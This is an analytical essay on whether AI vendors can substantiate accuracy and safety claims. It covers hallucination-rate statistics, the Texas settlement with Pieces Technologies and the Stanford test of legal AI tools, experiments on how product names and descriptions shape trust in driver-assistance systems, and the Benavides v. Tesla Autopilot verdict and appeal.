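| Summaries checked, all free of severe errors | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Pieces would therefore need about 300,000 summaries without a single severe error. One error would raise the requirement to about 474,000. These figures assume 95% confidence, which scientists use by convention and no statute requires, but 90% confidence would still require about 230,000 summaries without a severe error. Even a company telling the truth could easily fail this test, because if the real rate were half the advertised one, a check of 300,000 summaries would find at least one severe error 78% of the time.

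Checking is also slow. If a clinician needed five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, checking 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. If reviewers overlooked half of the severe errors, they would need to check twice as many summaries. A company could use another AI model to review the summaries, but it would then have to measure how many severe errors that model misses.

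Pieces had plenty of summaries to check. It had recently announced that it had produced more than 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At the advertised rate, up to 54 of these would have contained a severe hallucination. The strength of the evidence depends on how many summaries anyone checked, and how. The claim also doesn't specify whether the 100,000 refers to summaries, sentences or something else. If Pieces counted sentences, and a summary had 20 of them, the same rate would mean one severe error in every 5,000 summaries.

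Texas concluded that Pieces' figures were "likely inaccurate", but its announcement gave no measured rate. Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and maintains that it reported its hallucination rate accurately, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. The company graded errors on a severity scale and pointed out that the industry has no common scale for this kind of software. That is a fair point, but it is also a reason to explain the scale to buyers, because a seller that decides which errors are severe can reduce its severe error rate without changing the software.

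The public record therefore doesn't show whether the claim was false. But the arithmetic is a good reason to doubt that Pieces could support it, and making a claim without support is enough to violate the federal rule.

The case ended in September 2024 with an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that goes to a court for approval under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Section 17.58 Voluntary Compliance*. Pieces paid no fine. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), when Pieces advertises a measure of accuracy, it must either disclose what the measure means and how it calculated it, or have an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known limitations and about risks to patients from inaccurate output.

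The auditor looks like the better protection. A definition lets a hospital see what Pieces counted as severe, but the hospital still has to trust the count. Few hospitals could check 300,000 summaries, which is a reason not to assume that professional buyers can protect themselves. The law applies the same substantiation standard whether the buyer is a consumer or a business (Fleischaker, 2026, *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*).

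### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

By the same formula, no finite number of tests can prove an error rate of zero. LexisNexis nevertheless advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research tool Lexis+ AI. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested that tool and two from Thomson Reuters on 202 legal questions. Some were ordinary research questions, some concerned law that varies by place or had recently changed, and some contained a false premise. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it.

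Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about 17% of their answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%. GPT-4, a general chatbot model with no legal database attached, hallucinated in 43%. The legal tools did better than the chatbot, but they were far from free of hallucinations in the sense that matters to a lawyer.

With 202 questions, a result of 17% is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 22%. The test also included many questions chosen for their difficulty, so the rate for a law firm's routine searches could have been lower. LexisNexis could also argue that it promised only that the linked citations are real. Both companies have changed their products since the 2024 test, so a critic who quotes 17% as today's error rate makes the same mistake as a seller who advertises an old test result.

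### Demonstrations and satisfied users

Companies also support claims about AI with evidence that doesn't test accuracy. The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, has dealt with several such claims. Its decisions aren't legally binding, but regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers refer to them. Fleischaker lists three problems that the Division keeps finding: companies advertise features they haven't released, show demonstrations that the product can't consistently match, and base productivity claims on what users believe.

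In 2025 the Division recommended that Apple change or drop the words "Available Now" in its promotion of Apple Intelligence, because some of the features shown were not available when the advertising began. No study could have substantiated the claim, because buyers could not yet use those features.

A demonstration is evidence, but usually very little. Suppose a video shows a robot's first and only attempt at folding a shirt, with no tricks, and the robot succeeds. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt is compatible with a robot that succeeds one time in 20. Viewers will probably assume that the robot nearly always works. To support that impression, the company needs a success rate over many attempts.

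Claims about productivity are harder to judge because the seller may be reporting its survey results honestly. Microsoft had advertised the share of users who said its Copilot assistant made them more productive. The Division found in 2025 that this showed users felt more productive but did not support an objective claim that they got more done. A company choosing software for its staff wants to know how much more work they will finish, and it is likely to take the percentage as a measure of that, even if Microsoft only reported what users told it.

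Users are also poor judges of the errors that matter most to a reliability claim. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most participants who left a planted defect unfixed were confident in the result, so a survey would have recorded them as satisfied.

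## Do claims about AI change trust and behaviour?

Studies of cars with partial driving automation come closest to testing whether a claim raises trust and whether that trust changes what people do. These cars steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must keep watching the road.

### One car with two descriptions

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, gave 90 people different accounts of the same car, a 2018 Cadillac with Super Cruise, and then put them in it. Super Cruise works on mapped motorways and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road. That version could not change lanes or swerve, and it could hand back control without notice.

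The researchers, working for the AAA Foundation, a road safety charity, hid the Cadillac logos and assigned drivers at random. None of the drivers had driven a car with partial automation before. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed what the system could do, while the rest learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Within each half, a third read a booklet, a third watched a video and a third rode with a researcher who demonstrated the system on a freeway. Everyone then drove about 31 miles.

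Singer and Jenness seem too generous in maintaining that neither version contained false information or left out anything important for safety. The AutonoDrive materials called the system "self-driving", a term that they reserve in their own report for higher levels of automation. The DriveAssist passage about paying attention included an instruction not to use a hand-held device, but the matching AutonoDrive passage did not. So the experiment tests something closer to a misleading advertisement than to accurate but enthusiastic marketing.

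| Outcome | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected the system to avoid a car moving over from the next lane | 4% | 42% |
| More willing to talk on a hand-held phone than in an ordinary car | 13% | 45% |
| More willing to eat while driving | 27% | 65% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Took more than five seconds to take back control | 6% | 23% |

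All but two of the 90 drivers understood that they had to keep watching the road, but the AutonoDrive group overestimated how much the car would do if they did not. They were more confident in the system than the DriveAssist group in all eight collision scenarios on the questionnaire, although the training had told both groups that it responded only to vehicles in front. A driver can therefore know the rule and still think that breaking it is fairly safe.

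The figures for hands and feet come from video of the drive, so they measure behaviour. This behaviour was not misuse, because Super Cruise allows drivers to let go of the wheel. The extra time is a sign of confidence, and becomes overreliance only if the driver also stops watching or can't respond quickly.

The last row of the table matters most for safety, but it has the weakest support. Near the end of the outward journey, the system reached the edge of its map and returned control to the driver with a beep and a flashing red light. The percentages in that row represent roughly nine AutonoDrive drivers and two DriveAssist drivers. When Singer and Jenness tested for a difference using a four-second cut-off, the effect of branding was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). If branding made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The AAA Foundation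 for Traffic Safety's (2020) fact sheet reports the five-second result but omits the non-significant four-second test.

The setting also makes that result hard to interpret. A researcher in the passenger seat told slow drivers to take the wheel, which cut short the longest delays. Some drivers may have waited because the researcher seemed unconcerned. The drivers were also approaching an exit on a fairly straight road, so a slow response was less dangerous than it would have been with a lorry stopped ahead.

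The in-person demonstration had a clearer effect on how people drove. People who had watched a researcher use the system kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the booklet group and 49% for the video group. They were also the least likely to take back control within four seconds, and this difference was significant. Yet their questionnaire answers showed beliefs about the system that differed little from everyone else's. A demonstration may make people comfortable without changing the beliefs they report. The video group's low figure suggests that a promotional film may not have the same effect as a demonstration in the car.

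### Whether experience corrects the claim

In this experiment, people became more confident in the system after driving for half an hour on an easy road where almost nothing went wrong. This suggests that an exaggerated claim could still matter after an owner's first few trips. After the drive, 49% of the AutonoDrive group and 18% of the DriveAssist group expected the system to avoid a car moving over from the next lane. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly expected the system to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%.

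An earlier experiment by Beggiato and Krems (2013), which Singer and Jenness describe, had a different result. Fifty-one people read an accurate, incomplete or incorrect description of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and then used it on three simulator trips over six weeks. Their beliefs about the system became more accurate over that time. Those who had read an overstated description began with high trust and ended with the lowest trust of any group.

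Singer and Jenness suggest that the drivers in their study rarely met a situation that could prove them wrong. If so, experience corrects an inflated claim only when the product fails fairly often and the user notices. A system that fails once in 10,000 miles is safer per mile than one that fails once in 50, but its owner may go years without learning that the claim was inflated.

### What the experiment cannot separate

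The researchers changed the name, the wording, the photographs, the narrator's tone and the demonstrator's posture between the two versions. The AutonoDrive booklet, for example, showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head. A regulator therefore can't tell from the results whether forcing a company to rename its system would help if the rest of the marketing stayed the same. After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group thought that the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Many people therefore noticed the exaggeration, but these figures don't measure how much the name contributed to their mistakes.

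The experiment also had no group with a neutral description, so AutonoDrive may have raised confidence, DriveAssist may have lowered it, or both. If DriveAssist caused most of the gap, the result would suggest that warnings stressing a system's limits work, but it would be weaker evidence of harm from hype.

### What a name does by itself

A survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, comes closer to isolating the effect of a system's name. In 2018, interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers and asked each one what would be safe to do while using two systems, drawn at random from a list of five (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). The interviewers named each system but did not give its brand or describe it.

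In IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of respondents asked about "Autopilot", the name Tesla uses, thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For the other four names, the figure was 33% or less. Six percent thought a nap would be all right with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. Names were assigned at random, so differences between respondents can't easily explain the gap.

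But by 2018 many drivers had probably heard of Autopilot from the news or from Tesla owners, and the interviewers could not remove that knowledge. The survey therefore measures what the name "Autopilot" had come to suggest to drivers, which is what a regulator considering that name would want to know. It is less useful for predicting the effect of a new name.

The differences also varied by question. In IIHS's slides *MD CAV Driving automation research program* (2022), 37% of respondents thought drivers could keep a foot away from the pedals with Autopilot, and the same share thought so for Super Cruise. Only 68% thought talking with a passenger was safe with Autopilot on, though most people do that in any car. People's answers about safety in a telephone interview may therefore not match what they do on the road.

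### Why surveys of owners cannot isolate marketing

In a later IIHS survey, 53% of regular Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), which reports these figures, suggests that design and marketing probably contributed to the differences. Television advertisements for Super Cruise had shown drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song.

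Autopilot had the most misleading name in the telephone survey, but among owners, Super Cruise users were the most comfortable. The obvious explanation is that Super Cruise lets people drive with their hands in their laps, while the other two systems required hands on the wheel almost all the time. Marketing may well have contributed, but the survey of owners can't show that. An advertisement with clapping drivers shows something the car really permits, so its effect is hard to separate from the feature's.

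The systems also had different kinds of owners. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) surveyed about 200 owners of each system. A quarter of the Autopilot users were under 35, compared with 4% of the Super Cruise users. About 70% of both groups were men, compared with 52% of the ProPILOT users. The survey method differed too. Telephone interviews accounted for 90% of the Super Cruise responses, while two-thirds of the Autopilot users answered online, where it may be easier to admit to bad habits. Statistical adjustment could account for age and sex, but not easily for the possibility that people who already wanted to text at the wheel chose the car that made texting easiest.

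One comparison in the survey avoids that problem because it looks at the same people with the system on and off, so personality can't explain the difference. Among Super Cruise users, 49% said they texted at least sometimes with the system on, but only 14% did with it off. The figures were 44% and 18% for Autopilot, and 19% and 10% for ProPILOT Assist. But the comparison measures the effect of having the system on, regardless of what owners had heard about it, and it relies on them reporting their habits honestly.

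Observation of real driving suggests that partial automation can make drivers less attentive even when its name is modest. In a month-long study described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using Volvo's Pilot Assist than when driving unassisted. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier four-week trial of the same system, in which the higher rate of disengagement from driving appeared in the second part of the trial. Familiarity seems to cause some of the disengagement that critics attribute to advertising.

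To isolate the effect of marketing, researchers would need to compare owners of the same car who saw different advertisements for reasons unrelated to who they are. For example, they could study a campaign that reached some cities months before others.

### Accuracy figures, motives and placebos

It is easier to hold the product fixed with software, because a researcher can give everyone the same program and change only the description. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach did this in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). People predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model, and the researchers varied its stated accuracy.

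*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work by Yin and colleagues, who found that both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people saw for themselves affected trust. Yin and colleagues measured trust partly by how often people changed their own prediction to match the model's, so the result applies to behaviour as well as opinion. They also found that the effect of the stated accuracy could change with the accuracy people observed. Feedback can therefore weaken the effect of a false claim, at least when it arrives soon after each decision. But someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction may never find out whether the answer was right.

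Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested claims about a chatbot's motives in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*. Before people talked to the chatbot, the researchers told them that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. People who thought it was caring rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. The effects were stronger with the more sophisticated of the two chatbots tested. The study measured impressions after a short conversation, so it can't show that anyone went on to take bad advice.

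In placebo experiments, people are told that an AI is helping them when there is none. Kosch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told some participants that an adaptive AI was supporting them while they solved word puzzles. These participants expected to do better and still had inflated expectations afterwards. This is another reason to distrust a seller's survey of satisfied users, since people can believe an AI product helped them when it did not.

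In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, Kloft and colleagues (2024) tried to lower some participants' expectations by telling them that an AI would make them worse at recognising letters. Those participants still expected to perform well, and a replication had the same result. If people already have such strong faith in AI generally, one company's advertisement or warning may do little to change it. Misplaced trust would then come largely from years of news, films and other companies' promotions, and no single lawsuit could undo their effect.

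### What newer experiments add

The systems in these experiments were far weaker than current ones. The more recent experiments test parts of the same causal chain, but they don't repeat the earlier experiments with a seller's claims about a current model.

The evidence linking trust to behaviour is fairly good. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes experiments in which people repeatedly reported their trust in an AI assistant and then decided whether to take its advice. Higher trust went with more overreliance (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78), and lower trust went with more rejection of correct advice (correlations of −0.74 to −0.90). The correlations are this strong partly because the researchers grouped decisions by trust level and correlated the averages, which removes much of the variation between individual decisions. The researchers also didn't assign people to trust more or less, so these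 correlations alone don't show that trust caused the behaviour.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people a chatbot that answered three of six factual questions wrongly. Participants were free to look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Prior trust in chatbots had more influence on who checked than anything about the answer. Some people always checked, and others never did. Advertising could be one source of that trust and months of good answers another, but the experiment did not try to distinguish them.

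Yazan and colleagues randomly varied a chatbot's manner and found that people agreed with wrong answers more often when it was warm than when it was neutral. A friendly tone may have a similar effect to a false promise, even though a company that uses one makes no claim about accuracy and no regulator would test the tone against an error rate.

In their own experiment, Wang and colleagues showed 278 people real Amazon products, such as a camera and a dog leash, with positive or negative AI-written summaries of customer reviews. The summaries shifted people's attitudes and their intention to buy, especially when they appeared before the customers' own reviews. Participants often underestimated this influence. The products were not AI and nobody bought anything, but the result is a reason not to rely on asking owners whether an advertisement affected them, since they may not know.

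### Warnings and displays of uncertainty

There is little good evidence that the usual disclaimers reduce the excessive trust that claims about AI may create. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies relevant to chatbots that a company, hospital or employer offers as its own. General warnings that the AI can make mistakes were among the easiest measures to adopt, but had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment covered by the review, the standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, people became more sceptical of AI in general but remained just as susceptible to the specific false statements they saw.

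More specific information worked better. When researchers described where a system tended to fail, people became better at catching its errors in three tasks. Citing sources was associated with less reliance on wrong answers, probably because it makes answers easier to check. Explanations helped less because they could make people accept both right and wrong answers.

Wording matters as well. In an experiment with medical questions, Kim and colleagues (2024) had the AI express doubt in phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". People agreed with it less and got more answers right. Impersonal expressions of doubt had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant. As Yazan and colleagues point out, people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

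A warning can also make people reject good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson tested disclaimers, highlighting of uncertain text and other measures, using law school admission questions and estimation tasks. The measures reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. In a review by Raees and Papangelis, attempts to improve people's use of AI advice helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six.

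A warning can reduce overreliance and still make decisions worse. Suppose, for example, that an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a person working alone would get 70% right.

| What the person does | Wrong AI answers accepted | Total wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 10 | 10 |
| After a general warning, rejects 20 answers at random | 8 | 14 |
| After a specific warning, rejects 20 answers, including 8 of the wrong ones | 2 | 8 |

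After the general warning, the person rejects 20 answers, 18 of which are correct, and replaces them all with their own, six of which are wrong. The warning is therefore less successful than the middle column suggests. The specific warning works because it makes the person doubt the answers that are more likely to be wrong. This is a reason to require companies to disclose known weaknesses, such as poor results on children's doses, rather than display a line at the bottom of the screen about possible mistakes. A general warning can still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is much more dangerous than rejecting a correct one.

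### From belief to injury

Most of these studies measure outcomes well short of injury. The one that came closest used a driving simulator. Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), whose work Singer and Jenness summarise, gave drivers introductory material that either promoted or lowered trust in an automated car. Drivers who had read the trust-promoting version spent more time looking away from the road, responded more slowly when the car handed back control in a dangerous situation, and were more likely to crash.

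This experiment covers every step from claim to crash, but it has important limitations. The simulated car had a higher level of automation, which allows drivers to look away until they are prompted to take over, and people in a simulator do not fear for their lives. The material was also written to raise or lower trust as much as possible, which gives a larger contrast than an ordinary advertisement would.

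| Study | What differed | Furthest step measured |
|---|---|---|
| Teoh | Name of the system | Belief |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Stated motives of a chatbot | Belief |
| Wang and colleagues | AI summaries of product reviews | Intention |
| Mueller and colleagues | Car owned, which nobody assigned | Self-reported behaviour |
| Yin and colleagues | Stated accuracy | Observed behaviour in a harmless task |
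| Singer and Jenness | Name and emphasis together | Observed behaviour on a real road |
| Körber and colleagues | Material promoting or lowering trust | Crashes in a simulator |

The strongest evidence is that claims about AI change what people believe. In several experiments, people randomly given different descriptions of an AI system believed different things about it. The evidence that these claims change behaviour is reasonably good, though the tasks were short and mostly harmless. There is no experimental evidence here on whether misleading claims cause real injury, and there probably never will be, because no ethics board would let researchers mislead drivers in ways that could make them crash.

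Field studies could partly fill this gap, but none of the research described here tracked what people did with an AI product after seeing a real advertisement for it. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies, none of which varied an advertisement. They say that direct studies of organisations' chatbots in real settings are rare, and that the effect of a company's branding on users' judgement is understudied.

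The companies are in the best position to run such a study. Many show different advertisements to different customers to see which sells more, and some also record how customers use the product. A carmaker that did both could check whether buyers who saw the clapping drivers later triggered more warnings for looking away from the road.

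## Driver assistance: product names, crashes and verdicts

Tesla's driver-assistance systems are the AI products for which courts and regulators have examined together how the product was promoted, how drivers relied on it and how people were physically injured. Tesla's claims are public, its cars record how often drivers ignore warnings, and people hurt in crashes can sue. There is detailed evidence of how drivers behaved, but much less of which claims they had seen.

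### What the systems did and what Tesla said about them

In 2019, Tesla's Autopilot combined cruise control that kept a safe distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, quotes the owner's manual, which limited Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver" and told drivers never to depend on the cruise control to slow down enough for pedestrians. Full Self-Driving, a more expensive option, attempts much more of a journey, including turns on city streets. Both are partial driving automation, so the driver must watch the road and correct the car's mistakes.

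The lawsuits and investigations concern these claims:

- Tesla named the systems "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". From May 2021 its marketing also described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), an announcement from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.
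- A 2016 video told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Tesla staged parts of it, and one car crashed during filming.
- From October 2016, Tesla's website said that its new cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving.
- Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in 2016 that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Musk was also confident that the radar would detect any large or dense object and start braking, even for "an alien spaceship".
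- Tesla published a safety report that purported to show that its cars were far safer with Autopilot on. Autosteer was meant for highways, where crashes are rarer per mile, so a comparison like this partly measures the roads.

Some of Musk's other remarks were forecasts. In 2017 he predicted that owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars in about two years. Two days before the crash in the Florida case, he said that by the following year at the latest, human intervention would make driving less safe. The court's order described this as a claim that Autopilot did not need driver monitoring, but the quoted words are weaker, because Musk also expected the car to keep checking for hands on the wheel for at least six months. An owner who hears that supervision will soon be harmful has less reason to take it seriously now, even though a mistaken forecast is not a false statement about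 what the car can do today.

"Safer than human drivers" is ambiguous too. It could describe the car alone or a driver assisted by the car. Investors sued over Musk's statements in the federal courts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, chose the second reading and ruled for Tesla, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025). The court noted that Tesla had said the technology needed a "fully attentive driver". The Florida judge thought that ordinary consumers could take such remarks as a reason to let the car largely drive itself. That seems the more realistic reading for someone who hears the remark without the manual's warnings.

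### What federal investigators found

After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked them to get better at detecting when a driver had stopped paying attention, but Tesla did not respond to either recommendation.

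The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, later criticised both the design and the name of Autopilot. It said the system encouraged confidence because it did a lot of the driving and was easy to switch on, but its controls did too little to keep drivers attentive. It also said the name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control and so invites too much trust, while other carmakers generally used more conservative words such as "assist".

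In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to change their software, but the recall did not restrict Autosteer to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. It then began examining whether the recall had worked, and told Tesla of 20 crashes in recalled cars. A year earlier, Fortune's *Elon Musk lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety could* (2023) had reported at least 17 deaths linked to the possible defects NHTSA was investigating, a looser category.

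None of these counts shows how many deaths Autopilot caused, or what the drivers had heard about it. Some crashes involve Autopilot but not clearly overreliance on it. In Texas, a Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

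### The crash in Key Largo

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the case with the fullest public record of what a driver believed. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He then dropped a phone and bent down to find it.

The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alert about them. It ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was seriously injured. Tesla and the victims' side disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off the automatic emergency braking.

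McGee admitted knowing that the car was not self-driving and that reacting to stop signs was the driver's job. But McGee also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car. Drivers in the AutonoDrive experiment made much the same mistake.

The source of McGee's belief is unclear. No evidence showed that McGee had seen the 2016 video or heard Musk's remarks, including the one about radar, in which Musk promised almost exactly what the car failed to do. McGee recalled looking at information about the car and probably watching videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving without their hands. McGee did not think Musk's statements had influenced the purchase.

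Experience could also explain McGee's belief in Autopilot. McGee had owned the car for about three months, regularly drove 100 miles between Boca Raton and the Keys, and had Autopilot on for 84% to 91% of the driving time. That is perhaps 2,000 miles or more on Autopilot, which apparently worked well enough for McGee to keep using it. Promotion may have created the belief and experience strengthened it, but the court record is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

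### Evidence about design and evidence about marketing

The evidence about driver monitoring is much stronger. Autopilot checked whether drivers were paying attention by measuring the force of their hands on the wheel. After three ignored warnings, it shut off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, but could cancel one by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. On average, McGee was using Autopilot again 2.5 minutes later. On the day of the crash, McGee had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

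Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the victims' side, argued that a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have kept Autopilot off that day or made McGee more careful. Tesla replied that suspensions would have changed the timing of every later strikeout, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been available. That is a fair objection to the claim that Autopilot would have been off, but not to the claim that McGee would have been more careful. Tesla has since introduced a suspension policy. None of this evidence depends on what Tesla called the system or on any video it made.

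The evidence that marketing confused drivers was weaker. Mary Cummings, another expert for the victims' side, conceded that she had no scientific study or empirical data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users. The insurers' telephone survey does provide such data, but it can't show what McGee believed. Tesla's survey in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Judge Beth Bloom, who heard the case, called this a significant number of consumers, although 93% did not give that answer.

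Before the trial, Bloom dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim, the one most directly about marketing. Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had not relied on any such statement, and it made no difference whether McGee had. Bloom also dismissed a claim that Tesla had built this particular car incorrectly. The claims that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers went to a jury.

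Tesla's promotion was still relevant to the failure-to-warn claim. A company need not warn people about an obvious danger, and Tesla argued that the danger of looking away from the road was obvious. Bloom answered that Tesla's many statements about Autopilot might lead an ordinary consumer to think otherwise. Because the test is what a reasonable person would think, the victims' side could use statements that McGee may never have encountered.

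Bloom also doubted that Tesla's warnings were adequate. On-screen messages told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so Bloom considered them closer to instructions than warnings. The manual mentioned both, but McGee had not read it. A driver who hasn't read the manual normally can't challenge its contents, but Cummings testified that Tesla's electronic manual was hard to access, so the jury could decide whether Tesla was partly to blame.

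### The verdict and the appeal

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* predicted that Musk's statements and the 2016 video would feature in the trial. It also described the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides Leon and Angulo had done nothing comparable to that driver's drinking.

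In August 2025 the jury found McGee, who had already settled, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and put total compensatory damages at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to the Insurance Journal. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. The verdict was the first by a federal jury about a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

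The verdict does not establish that advertising caused the crash. The trial covered only strict liability, under which a company can be responsible for a defective product or an inadequate warning even if it was not careless. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla in the appeal, points out that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. Nobody can tell whether the videos, the strikeouts or the car's failure to brake persuaded the jurors.

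Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Bloom refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. As of early December 2026, the appeal seems to be pending.

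The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out business groups' case against holding Tesla liable. The victims' side had argued that the car also needed a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019, that ordinary buyers would not have expected them, and that braking for more hazards would produce more false alarms and perhaps more rear-end collisions. It adds that drivers already know that distraction can kill.

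The victims' side has a good answer on the first feature. Tesla stated in its manual that Autosteer was not for roads like this one, yet let drivers use it there. Cummings testified that General Motors and Ford did not let their systems operate outside the conditions those systems could handle. This suggests that the restriction was practical, though two rivals are too few to establish an industry custom.

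Causation is harder for the victims' side to prove. Its experts conceded that McGee might have reached for the phone and crashed without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. Bloom thought that experts need not be certain.

Tesla's supporters seem to have a stronger case against the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that Florida law rules them out when a manufacturer meets industry standards, tries to reduce risks, or is less to blame than someone else, and that all three apply to Tesla. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Bloom distinguished that case because the evidence in this one indicated that Tesla had known of the danger since the NTSB's warning and could have fixed it. The victims' side argued that Tesla had delayed a fix because misuse of the system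 still gave it useful data.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla and want the court to reverse the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla would owe about $170 million in all with that cap, or about $85 million with the one-to-one ratio that the Washington Legal Foundation proposes. Electrek argues that it would be strange to protect a company that the trial judge had punished for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had said did not exist.

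A California lawsuit could have tested more directly whether promotion had misled a driver. In February 2023 Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died when a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine at 70 mph. The suit alleged that Tesla's advertising had led Mendoza Martinez to believe the car "would drive itself". Tesla replied that the driver had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car. The judge let the case continue because the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading", but did not find that it had misled anyone. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms.

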